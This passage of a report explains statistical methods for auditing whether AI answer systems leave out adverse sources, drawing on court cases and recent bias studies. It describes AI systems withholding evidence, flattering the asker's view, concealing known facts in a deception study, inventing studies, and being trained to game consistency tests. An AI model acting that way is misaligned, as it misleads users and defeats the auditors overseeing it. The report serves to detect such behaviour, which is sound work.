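The test detects bias only if the system consistently favours one side. If it favoured one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, the differences would cancel. *z* is also a poor measure of the size of the shortfall because it depends on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, a system that still left out a fifth of the expected adverse citations would score −13, though a reader of any one answer would be no worse off.

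The test depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the questions are independent. If related questions doubled the variance, *z* would be −2.9 instead of −4.1, and the correction for this should be part of planning the sample. The second is equal citability, meaning that only a document's side affects its chance of being cited, which is never exactly true.

Search engines' results overlap little, so answers will also cite pages that the auditor's searches missed. Some of these will report a study or an event already in the pool, and the auditor can match them to it. The test leaves out the rest, so if an answer cites eight documents and only five match the pool, $n_i$ is 5. Under equal citability, those five are still a random draw from the pool, so the test remains valid despite the missing pages. The auditor should still label the other three, because if they are mostly adverse,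 the system may have conveyed the opposing case through them.

### When some pages are easier to cite than others

Suppose that ten of the documents for each question rank high in search results and ten rank low. Two of the high-ranked documents are adverse, and six of the low-ranked ones are. On half of the questions the system cites three high-ranked documents and two low-ranked ones, and on the other half it cites four and one, choosing within each group regardless of side. On average, it will then cite 1.8 adverse documents per answer on the first half of the questions and 1.4 on the second. That comes to 160 in total, so rank alone could explain the entire shortfall.

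To allow for several such features together, the auditor can use *conditional logistic regression*. The model gives each document *j* a score,

$$s_j = \beta \,\text{adverse}_j + \gamma_1 \text{rank}_j + \gamma_2 \text{authority}_j + \gamma_3 \text{date}_j + \gamma_4 \text{length}_j + \gamma_5 \text{access}_j,$$

where adverse is 1 for adverse documents and 0 for the others, and access records whether the system could open the page. The probability that the answer cites a particular set *C* of five documents is

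$$P(C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{j \in C} s_j\right)}{\sum_{|S|=5} \exp\left(\sum_{j \in S} s_j\right)}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all 15,504 possible sets. Software then finds the coefficients that maximize the probability of the sets the system cited. The model compares documents only within the same pool, so differences between questions, such as how much has been written on the subject, cancel out.

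The main quantity is $e^\beta$, the odds of a citation for an adverse document relative to a favourable one that matches it on every other feature in the model. In the example, $e^\beta$ is about 0.65 when the model has no other features, and the standard score test of whether β is zero is then the Mantel–Haenszel test again. With rank included, $e^\beta$ would be close to 1.

An auditor can include only features that someone has thought to record, so it helps to know which ones affect citations. Their separate effects are hard to measure because the features are correlated. Highly ranked pages are usually more relevant, and articles in prestigious journals may be more rigorous. Two experiments from 2026 changed one feature at a time.

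Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had GPT-5.4 answer 130 everyday questions using its own web searches, each of which returned five pages. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared in the top position and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth. The researchers then picked pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, swapped the two pages in the saved record of the conversation without changing anything else, and had the model write the final answer again.

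The 42-point gap nearly vanished, as the higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by only 7.9 points over 113 pairs, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In another 56 pairs, the estimated effect was exactly zero, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Position itself probably explains little of the original gap, most of which may reflect the relevance and quality that put a page at the top. The steep decline with rank that Chen and Koudas recorded for ChatGPT was also observational, so it too may partly reflect relevance and quality.

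Selvam and Ghosh also had another model rewrite one page of each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and with headings and lists, keeping the same facts. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84) because the answering model cited it in more sentences. The structured version was also more likely to be cited at all, by 4.5 percentage points, but this effect was less clear (interval −1.4 to 10.4).

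This is a reason to count each cited document once, however many sentences link to it. If company pages use headings and lists while complaints are written in long paragraphs, a count of links could show a shortfall that comes largely from layout. Layout affects a count of documents less, though the interval doesn't rule out some effect.

The same experiment gives another reason to distrust single answers. When the researchers regenerated 120 answers without changing anything, 15% of them changed in whether they cited the page under study.

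Both pages in each pair supported the same fact, so these results don't show how GPT-5.4 treats pages that disagree. They also come from one model with one search provider. The model gave a median of 29 citations per answer, and a system that gives only three or four might be more sensitive to position.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested whether prestige affects which papers AI models recommend. They asked eight models to pick the best of ten papers for each of 250 computer science research questions. Each paper came with its title, abstract, venue, citation count and author details. The researchers then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between prominent and obscure papers. The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations. GPT-5.4 changed 22.4%, and Llama 3.1, a small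 open model, changed 63.2%.

Some of those changes may be random, since the researchers ran the models at default settings, where the same prompt can produce different choices. The changes also favored prestige less consistently than the headline figure suggests. After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations moved to a paper with higher prestige. When the researchers instead gave middling papers elite credentials, 68.2% did. But the models chose the papers with inflated credentials only 1.06 times as often as expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. So credentials clearly affect which paper a model picks, but it is less clear that the best models simply prefer the most prestigious one.

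The experiment still helps an auditor decide what to record. In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none, so an auditor who codes "authority" by university would miss most of the effect. A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether prestige influenced its recommendation. Strict instructions to ignore prestige cut the share of explanations that mentioned it by 24 points, but the share of changed recommendations by only 13. Jinadu and colleagues tested models that recommended one paper from a supplied list, and a system that writes a cited answer from web pages may behave differently.

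### When an adjustment hides the bias

In the example, the shortfall disappeared once the model included rank. Whether that clears the system depends on where the ranks came from.

Suppose the search positions came from the audited system's own search, which ranks critical pages lower because they are critical. Suppose also that, among pages at the same position, the part of the system that writes the answer is equally likely to cite either side. The result adjusted for position then shows no bias, even though readers get 160 adverse citations instead of 200, because the adjustment removes the step at which the system lost the evidence. Statisticians call position a *mediator* here because it lies on the path between the cause (which side a page favours) and the effect (whether the answer cites it).

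The definition of selective omission holds only relevance and quality constant, so the main test should adjust for only those two, using grades from labellers who can't see the system's ranking. The auditor can then add rank, authority and the other features to learn how the omission happened. If a shortfall of 60 citations drops to 20 when the model includes rank, about 40 were lost through the ranking and the other 20 at a later step or through a feature not yet in the model.

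Developers could fairly object that this holds them responsible for harmless habits. A system that prefers recent pages will miss adverse evidence when that evidence is old, even if nobody meant to favor a side. That is still selective omission, but it is a much less serious charge than suppressing criticism. To allege suppression, an auditor needs to find a shortfall of adverse sources that remains after adjusting for date.

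Authority is the hardest feature to decide whether to adjust for. A journal's reputation is some evidence of quality, which is a reason to adjust for it. But when Jinadu and colleagues changed only the credentials, the models' choices changed too. If critical studies of a product tend to appear in minor journals, a model that relies on reputation will omit good ones, and adjusting for authority will treat those omissions as legitimate. Grading each study's methods directly avoids this problem but requires more reading.

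Adjusting for document length can similarly hide missing evidence. In the CiteChoice experiment, each search result contained at most 10,000 characters of page text. If a system with that limit retrieves a long regulatory report whose criticisms begin on page 30, the criticisms never reach the model. A regression would adjust for the lower citation rate of long documents, even though the developer chose the cutoff and could change it.

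The auditor can't adjust for source type if every adverse document is a forum thread and every favourable one is a company page. The data then can't show whether the AI omits documents because they are forum threads or because they are critical. The auditor needs to find critical company pages or favourable forum threads, perhaps by choosing different questions.

### What courts have made of missing jurors and teachers

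US courts have argued for decades about when a group's underrepresentation, relative to its share of the pool, shows that people were excluded. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered how Hidalgo County, Texas, chose its grand juries, which decide whether to indict a suspect. Commissioners appointed by a judge picked the candidates by hand. Rodrigo Partida, whom one of these juries had indicted, argued that the commissioners discriminated against Mexican-Americans.

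According to the census, 79.1% of the county's population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service, so a random draw would have included about 688 Mexican-Americans. The records showed 339. The Court worked out the standard deviation as

$$\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12,$$

which puts the observed number about 29 standard deviations below the expected one. It put the likelihood of such a gap arising by chance at less than 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>, and noted that for samples this large, social scientists would already doubt that the draw was random at two or three standard deviations.

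The Court used the binomial distribution, which assumes that each draw leaves the pool unchanged. This assumption has little effect when 870 people are drawn from a county of 181,535. With five documents drawn from 20, it would overstate the standard deviation, giving a *z* of −3.7 instead of −4.1 in the invented example.

Texas objected that the census was the wrong pool because jurors had to be able to read and write, so the Court tried a narrower one. Among people over 25 with some schooling, 65% had Spanish surnames, which gives an expected number of about 566. The observed number, 339, was still about 16 standard deviations lower. The Court preferred not to rest its decision on this calculation, since no lower court had examined the assumptions behind it. An auditor can rely on this kind of calculation more freely, to show that the shortfall remains even with the pool the developer would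 choose.

The Court relied on the arithmetic together with the commissioners' wide discretion and their ability to easily recognise Spanish surnames. These facts created a presumption of intentional discrimination, and the State then had to explain the numbers. Texas called the judge who had appointed the commissioners but never the commissioners themselves, the only people who could describe how they had chosen. The Court ruled for Partida by five votes to four. It added that a commissioner's bare assurance that race had played no part would not have been enough.

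This ruling is about juries and has no legal force over AI systems, but its order of proof is a sensible model for an audit. An outsider can show that adverse sources are missing, while only the developer has the logs and ranking rules that could explain why. Once the shortfall is large, a regulator could reasonably ask the developer for them and give little weight to a statement that the system is neutral.

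Courts have also refused to infer much from small samples. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner asked the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to judge jury selection by the figures for 1977 alone. The court replied that one year was too small a sample to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, and considered the figures from 1971 to 1977 instead.

The choice of pool mattered far more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had accused a suburban St. Louis school district of refusing to hire Black teachers. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with all teachers in the city and county, of whom 15.4% were Black. The district said the city didn't belong in the comparison, because the city's schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black.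 In the county alone, 5.7% of teachers were Black.

| Pool | Black teachers | Expected among 405 hired | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 |

The Court sent the case back without choosing between them, and asked the trial court to find out, among other things, how much the city's policy had changed the make-up of its staff and whether its teachers would have preferred to work in the suburbs.

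The invented example is just as fragile. Suppose that three of the eight adverse documents for each question come from a complaints database that the system can't open. Without them, the pool has 17 documents, 5 of them adverse, and the expected number of adverse citations over 100 questions falls from 200 to 147. The same 160 citations are now slightly more than expected. The accusation therefore depends on those three documents per question, and the auditor has to justify including them before the *z* of −4.1 can support it.

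Justice Stevens, dissenting in Hazelwood, reasoned that the city was plainly part of the market because about a third of the district's newly hired teachers lived there when it hired them. Similarly, if an AI system cites a complaints database in some of its answers, the developer can hardly claim that the database was out of reach in the others. Stevens also thought the true expected number was probably between the two extremes, perhaps 30 or 40 teachers. An auditor can likewise report the result for a range of plausible pools, which is more honest than defending one.

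The school district wanted an even narrower comparison, with the people who had applied for jobs. The Court agreed that reliable figures on applicants would be very relevant. Justice White joined the decision, but in a separate opinion, published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), he expressed reservations about how little attention applicants had received. For an AI system, the retrieved set corresponds to the applicants. If the logs are complete, comparing against that set ends arguments about what the system could have found.

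Comparing the sources an AI system uses only with those it retrieved can also hide a biased search. In the early 1960s, the Hazelwood school district sent recruiters to predominantly white colleges and did not seriously recruit at either of Missouri's two predominantly Black four-year colleges. An employer that recruits this way shapes its applicant pool, and may then treat every applicant fairly. An AI system similarly shapes its retrieved set through the search terms it writes, so a fair selection from that set does not show that the search was fair.

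### Estimating the evidence that no search found

*Capture–recapture*, a method used to count fish, can estimate how many items two searches both missed. If one search finds 40 adverse items and another finds 30, with 20 in common, the simple formula gives a total of 60.

That formula tends to give totals that are too high when the numbers are small, and it breaks down entirely if the searches share nothing. Chapman's formula corrects for this:

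$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{21} - 1 \approx 60.$$

The correction hardly matters with numbers this large, but for two sets of 4 and 3 items that share 1, it would lower the estimate from 12 to 9.

The two searches found 50 different items between them, so about 10 remain unseen. The standard deviation of the estimated total is about 5, so the number of unseen items could be anywhere from 0 to about 20.

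Famous items, which both searches tend to find, can cause a far larger error. Suppose there are 140 adverse items, 20 famous and 120 obscure. The first search finds all 20 famous items and 20 obscure ones. The second finds 18 famous items and 12 obscure ones. If the obscure finds overlap only by chance, the searches share 2 of them, plus the 18 famous items. The auditor again sees searches of 40 and 30 items with 20 in common, and estimates a total of 60. The searches have found 50 different items, so the estimate implies that 10 are unseen when 90 are. The famous items make the searches look thorough, although the first found only a sixth of the obscure items and the second a tenth.

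The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one search covers mainly published papers and the other mainly unpublished results, because they will find few of the same sources however thorough they are. The best pair of searches covers the same literature by different methods. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness* describes an early attempt at this, in which researchers compared an electronic search for trials in one diabetes journal with a hand search of the same journal.

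Medical reviewers have mostly used the method to decide when to stop searching. In *Estimating the Horizon of Articles to Decide When to Stop Searching*, Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith (2007) applied it retrospectively to a review of trials of decision tools for osteoporosis. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* later tested the method on four databases and supported this use. In a review of trauma care that had found 40 articles, the method estimated that the search had missed another 3, with an interval from 0 to 6.

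These results are encouraging but don't validate the method, since nobody knows how many articles the trauma review missed. Two searches with the same blind spot would also produce a low estimate, and there is direct evidence that such blind spots exist. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that databases contained but searches had failed to find. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches found, and 28% dated from before 1991, compared with 17%. Two searches that both rely on abstracts will tend to miss the same papers.

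A language model that screens the results can also cause relevant papers to be missed. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test in which 18 models screened papers for three medical reviews. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model rejected more than half of the relevant papers. One model was 96% accurate on a review of 4,496 papers despite rejecting all 172 relevant ones, because almost all the papers were irrelevant. Several of the models were small, and newer ones may do better. But if the same model screens both searches, the relevant papers it rejects will be missing from both lists, and capture–recapture can't reveal them.

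For disputed questions on the web, the estimate is safest treated as a rough minimum, because every search engine tends to find the best-known pages. The Mantel–Haenszel test doesn't need the estimate, because it uses only documents in the pool. The estimate matters when the auditor compares all of a system's citations with the pool, or wants to say how much adverse evidence exists. The auditor can then also check the pool against the system's citations. If the system's answers keep citing sound adverse studies that neither search found, the pool is missing evidence.

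## Asking the same question in different words

An evidence pool takes a long time to assemble, and the developer of the audited system can dispute any document in it. An auditor can ask the same system the question again in different words to get a reference that is harder to dispute. If the system cites a regulator's warning about a product when a sceptic asks but omits it when a believer asks, the developer can't claim that the warning was impossible to find.

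Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed the underlying idea for a different problem, evaluating a model that is better at its task than any human. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether the model's answers obey rules that right answers must obey. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. In each case the evaluator can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

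Differences in cited evidence prove less, because two answers can cite different studies and both represent a large literature fairly. The auditor therefore has to show that the cited evidence changes more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording, and that the change depends on which side the evidence favours.

### Three ways to change a question

A *neutral paraphrase* rewords a question without changing its meaning or taking a side. The auditor might ask "Is X safe?" and then "What does research show about the safety of X?" A fair system may cite different pages each time, but the balance of favorable and adverse evidence should stay about the same. If the balance swings from one paraphrase to the next, what readers learn depends on how they happen to word the question. If adverse evidence is scarce under every paraphrase, that scarcity is the system's default and needs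 an explanation.

A *flipped presupposition* is a pair of questions that presuppose opposite conclusions, such as "Why is X safe?" and "Why is X unsafe?" If the first answer omits adverse evidence and the second omits favourable evidence, the system is slanting its answers toward the view each question implies. If both answers omit adverse evidence, the slant is the same for both questions, so the implied view can't explain it.

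The auditor can also *ask directly for the opposing evidence*, such as "What is the strongest evidence that X is unsafe?" If sound adverse studies appear only then, the system could find them but left them out of its default answer. It may not have retrieved them for the neutral question, though, because a direct request leads to different search terms.

Many systems will both follow the asker and lean one way. With $a_s$ and $a_u$ as the adverse share of the sources cited for the "safe" and "unsafe" wordings, and $a_p$ as the adverse share of the evidence pool, the auditor can separate the two:

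$$\text{following} = a_u - a_s, \qquad \text{slant} = a_p - \frac{a_s + a_u}{2}.$$

Here are three invented systems, for a pool that is half adverse:

| System | Adverse share, "Why is X safe?" | Adverse share, "Why is X unsafe?" | Following | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 0 points |
| B | 18% | 22% | 4 points | 30 points |
| C | 5% | 55% | 50 points | 20 points |

System A tells people what they seem to want to hear. System B withholds adverse evidence from everyone, and system C does some of each. The slant formula works best when the evidence is split fairly evenly. If only 10% of the pool were adverse, a system that gave every asker only evidence for their own side would average 50% adverse evidence, which would look like a strong preference for it. For a lopsided pool, the auditor should measure the slant with neutrally worded questions instead.

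### Separating wording from chance

AI answers vary even when the wording of the question stays the same. When Grossman and colleagues repeated identical queries to Gemini, the cited sources had a similarity of 0.46. An auditor who asked Gemini a question once in each of two wordings and got the same score could not conclude that the wording caused the difference in sources.

A *permutation test* handles this by using the repeats to measure chance variation. Suppose the auditor asks a question in two wordings, five times each. For every pair of answers, the auditor calculates the Jaccard similarity of the studies and events they cite, then takes

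$$T = \text{average similarity within a wording} - \text{average similarity between wordings}.$$

If wording makes no difference, the labels on the answers are interchangeable. The auditor can therefore recalculate *T* for each of the 126 ways to divide the ten answers into two groups of five. The probability that the actual division gives the largest *T* by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

A large *T* shows that the wording changed the evidence in the answers, but it doesn't show whether the change favoured one side. To test that, the auditor can shuffle the same labels and compare counts of adverse studies. Suppose five answers to "Why is X safe?" cite 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0 adverse studies, and five answers to "Why is X unsafe?" cite 2, 3, 1, 3 and 2. The totals are 4 and 11. Of the 252 ways to choose which five answers carry the "unsafe" label, 10 give that group a total of 11 or more, so the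 probability of a total that high would be 4.0% if the wording had no effect.

With three repeats of each wording, there are only 10 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, so the similarity test can't give a probability below 10% for a single question. The auditor can still combine many questions by shuffling the wording labels within each question and adding up the results.

The shuffle is valid only if nothing but the wording differs between the groups. If the auditor asks all the believer's questions on Monday and all the sceptic's on Friday, a news story on Wednesday could cause the difference in answers. The auditor should ask the questions in random order over the same few hours, in fresh sessions with memory of past conversations switched off.

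The auditor may also mistake the effect of one sentence for the effect of a viewpoint. For example, the word "unsafe" might match injury lawyers' websites when "dangerous" would not. Because the claim is about viewpoints, the auditor needs several wordings on each side and should shuffle whole wordings, keeping all the repeats of each wording together. With three wordings per side, there are only 20 ways to assign the sides, so here too the auditor needs many questions.

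Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, show why the repeats matter. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 subjects, repeating the same questions 100 times and each time describing the person asking as a different synthetic American, with an age, sex, occupation and other details. A program converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning and averaged the similarity between them, with 1 for identical meaning. The average across all models was 0.86, ranging from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

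Gemini's low score could mean that it tailors facts to the user or that it gives varied answers to everyone. To find out which, Banyas and colleagues ran a control in which each model answered the same person 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than answers to the same person. By the sign test, if persona made no difference, at least 20 of 25 models would show this pattern only 0.2% of the time. When the researchers compared which people, agencies and organisations the answers named, only 14 of the 25 models varied more between different people than across repeated answers to the same person. At least 14 would do so by chance 35% of the time.

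The names are the more relevant measure of withheld evidence, because similarity of meaning also falls when only the style changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 a simpler account of border security, with an analogy to showing a library card, which lowered its similarity without necessarily removing any evidence. The control also covered only one subject, the health effects of genetically modified food, on which models were slightly more consistent than average. Comparing it with all 15 subjects would therefore exaggerate the effect of personas. The study is decent evidence that models change their emphasis to suit the user, but weak evidence that they change which facts they supply.

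### What the system can supply

After asking a question in many ways, the auditor can pool every item that appeared in any answer. The system can supply at least these items, since it has already produced each one. The auditor should still check that each item exists, because a model pressed for opposing studies may invent some.

Absence from the pool means more as the number of answers grows. If an item appears in each answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers all lack it is

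$$(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at 0.3, the chance that ten answers all lack the item is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8%. With *p* at 0.1, the chance is 35%, and the auditor would need 29 answers to bring it below 5%. Answers collected in one afternoon may not be independent, though. If the search engine is missing a page that day, every answer will lack it, so it helps to spread the repeats over several days and use every wording on each day.

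The pool can replace an outside search if the auditor builds it symmetrically. Suppose ten requests for evidence against the safety of X and ten requests for evidence in its favour produce 12 adverse and 15 favourable studies that exist and pass the materiality rule. The auditor then looks for these 27 studies in ten answers to the neutral question. If the answers include adverse studies 24 times out of a possible 120 and favourable ones 75 times out of a possible 150, the inclusion rates are 20% for adverse studies and 50% for favourable ones. The auditor can test this gap across many questions with the Mantel–Haenszel method.

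An audit needs to ask for evidence on both sides, because any system will produce more adverse evidence when asked for it. That increase alone shows only that the system responded to the request. The evidence of a slant is that material from one side needs prompting more often than material of the same quality from the other. This comparison leaves out items that the system never supplies, so if those are mostly adverse, it understates the slant.

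A developer might face the harsher charge that its system knew about an item and hid it. Wu and colleagues built a test of that kind from logic puzzles, where they could be sure the model had the evidence because they had put it in the prompt. Each puzzle listed who could contact whom, in shuffled order, and asked whether one person could reach another through the rest. In some puzzles a link was missing, so the right answer was no. The researchers then asked a shorter question about two people on either side of the same gap. Their score was

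$$\delta = P(\text{wrong on the long question and right on the short one}).$$

A model with a high score often ignores the gap in the longer question, then recognises it when the question is simple. The researchers had a language model reword the puzzles, and they also asked each one in reversed form ("whether A cannot contact B") to cancel out any general preference for the word "yes". For most of the 16 models, the score rose as the chains grew longer. Of the four models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, o3-mini tended to deny connections that existed, which they call concealment, and the other three tended to invent connections.

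They acknowledge that *δ* alone can't distinguish deception from difficulty, because a model that loses track of 40 names and guesses will also fail the long question and pass the short one. They therefore combine it with a second score for whether the errors tend in one direction, which makes random guessing a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a systematic weakness in reasoning. An auditor has the same problem with direct requests. A general question about safety gives a system dozens of findings to choose from, and a narrow request gives it few, so an adverse study that appears only on request may have been left out of the general answer for lack of space, even if the selection was fair. The mirrored request for favourable studies can show whether the selection was fair, but not whether anyone or anything intended the result.

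### Published tests with opposing prompts

The AI companies' own tests of political bias use opposing prompts, though none of them compares lists of cited sources. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The two prompts in a pair made the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as asking for a persuasive essay or the research that backs a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and was also one of the six models tested. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

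| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them. Anthropic warns that these instructions can noticeably change the scores, so GPT-5's lower figure may not apply to ChatGPT.

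A system can score 100% on this measure by arguing whichever side each user requests, equally well. If it writes equally strong cases for and against gun control on request, the pair counts as even-handed, although each reader sees only one side. Anthropic therefore also counted answers that acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. But many of the prompts asked for persuasive writing, which doesn't need to include counterarguments. An auditor looking for withheld evidence would learn more from the prompts that ask what research supports a position or ask the model to evaluate the evidence.

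The grades are only moderately reliable. When GPT-5 also graded the pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, but two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This is a serious weakness in a test for withholding, because polite answers with no evidence are one of the things the auditor is trying to catch.

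*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) provides some evidence that the measure responds to real slant. Harris and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on articles written from progressive or conservative positions, and its even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When they labelled each training article with its slant and asked the trained model to be unbiased, it scored 64.8%. The grader was a model related to the one that wrote the training articles, which they say may have inflated the gain from the labels.

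Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still includes a section on even-handedness.

Scores depend heavily on the grading rules. Phan and colleagues also used paired prompts, but they penalised even slight asymmetries, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3%. A developer can report a score in the nineties and a critic one in the thirties for closely related models, and both can be telling the truth, so an auditor should publish the rules with the result.

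OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of bias. One of these, *asymmetric coverage*, is closer to withheld evidence because it includes omitting legitimate perspectives, as well as emphasising one over others, when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided explanation.

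OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common forms of bias. Charged liberal questions pulled answers further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. This pattern resembles system C in the invented example, because answers mostly shifted toward the asker's side but shifted further for liberal questions. Bias scores for the two GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier models, among which o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) had the highest scores.

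The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. If one response in a hundred were political, the same estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of those. The test also excludes web search, because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. It can therefore reveal what a model leaves out when it answers without searching, but not which sources a search-based answer leaves out.

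The most detailed evidence on wording comes from Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*. They tested ten models from nine developers on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one condition they changed only the contested terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". In another they changed the premise, so one version of an immigration question mentioned pressure on public services and the other economic growth. They asked each question five times, both as multiple choice and as an open question, and placed the answers on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other.

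Using one side's terms moved the average answer 0.74 points towards that side, and changing the premise moved it 1.14 points. The effect of terms appeared in every model and both formats, and it remained in an analysis that grouped related results by topic.

In the seven open-weight models, changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of matched pairs. In the three closed models it did so in 4.2%, mostly because of GPT-6 Luna. The reversal rate on open questions is uncertain. For the seven open-weight models it was 9.8% by the combined verdict of three judge models, but it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% when a single judge did the scoring. The combined verdict matched human readers on which side an answer took 80.5% of the time, so some apparent reversals may be labelling errors. Random errors wouldn't consistently move the average towards the wording used, so the average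 shift is the firmer result.

An auditor writing neutral paraphrases should keep contested words the same and vary the rest of the sentence, because swapping one everyday term for another can make a question favor one side. The effect of these terms varies by subject, and was about four times as large for questions on Gaza as for questions on immigration.

The shifts also need not be symmetrical. Compared with answers to plain survey questions, wording from one side moved answers 0.74 points and wording from the other only 0.23. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that models may respond differently to wording that agrees with their existing stance. In another condition, they told the model about the user, and a stated political ideology mattered far more than age, race, gender or education. An auditor posing as both a believer and a sceptic should therefore state an opinion in each role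 rather than rely on demographic hints.

All of these results concern the position an answer takes. A model could change its position without changing the studies it cites, or the reverse. The effect of wording on position is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with cited evidence as the outcome.

### When different questions deserve different answers

A developer can reply that evidence should often change with the wording of the question. Someone who asks why a drug is unsafe wants to know its risks, and a good pharmacist would focus on them. Venkit and colleagues' debate questions invited one-sided answers in the same way.

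The objection is strongest when the two prompts ask about different things. One of OpenAI's example prompts asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. Its conservative counterpart asks why the military isn't making the border safer. Reasonable answers would draw on different facts, so comparing their sources would reveal little about selective omission. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their study's premise questions. Immigration can strain public services and also help the economy. A model that agreed with both multiple-choice statements would be consistent, but the scoring would record a shift towards each side in turn.

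OpenAI's standard partly answers this. It allows a model to match the user's tone but requires coverage and factual grounding to stay neutral, unless the user asks for one side. An auditor can apply this by comparing only the findings that an answer to either wording must include. If a regulator has withdrawn a drug, the answer to "Why is this drug safe?" has to mention it, however the user feels about the drug. Such findings score 5 on Dejl and colleagues' relevance scale, meaning that no valid answer could leave them out. Items that are useful for one question and optional for the other can vary without being treated as withheld evidence.

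The auditor can also compare how the system treats people who presuppose that X is safe with how it treats people who presuppose the opposite. Suppose it volunteers a material counterexample to 40% of each group. It may be too accommodating to both, but it doesn't favour either. If the figures are instead 10% and 60%, it challenges people who presuppose that X is unsafe six times as often as those who presuppose that it is safe. The usefulness of answering the question asked doesn't explain that difference.

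When a question is settled, the system's answer should stay much the same after the question is flipped. Good answers to "Why does the measles vaccine cause autism?" and "Why doesn't the measles vaccine cause autism?" would cite much the same studies and reach the same conclusion. A system with a fixed slant would produce the same pattern, so the auditor still needs the graded pool to judge whether the quality of the evidence on each side justifies it.

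### The consistent omitter

A system that always omits the same item is consistent. If it has a rule never to cite a particular report, it will omit the report however the question is paraphrased or flipped. The permutation test will not detect the omission, and the pooled answers will lack the report however many the auditor collects.

Existing consistency scores have this property by design. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, *δ* is near zero for a model that is always right and for one that is always wrong in the same way. Banyas and colleagues rank Grok 4 first because it told different people similar things, and they note that their method can't verify whether those things are true. The method also can't detect information that the model left out of every answer.

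The problem gets worse if developers train their systems to pass the test. Suppose a system shows a critical study to sceptics and hides it from believers. The developer can remove the inconsistency by showing the study to everyone or by hiding it from everyone, and a test that measures only consistency will score both fixes equally. An auditor who tracks scores over time should therefore check whether the pool of items the system can supply shrinks as its consistency improves.

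Rewording a question can expose an omission, but consistent answers don't show that the system withholds nothing, because it may leave out the same evidence every time. To look for a constant omission, the auditor needs an item from outside the system, such as a report that the independent search found and the system never cited, and can then ask about it by name. If the system describes the report accurately, it could reach the report and left it out of every general answer. If it replies that no such report exists, it has made a false statement that anyone can check. A refusal to discuss the report is also visible. But naming the report gives the system better search terms than an ordinary reader would have, so an accurate description doesn't show that the report was easy to find from the general question.

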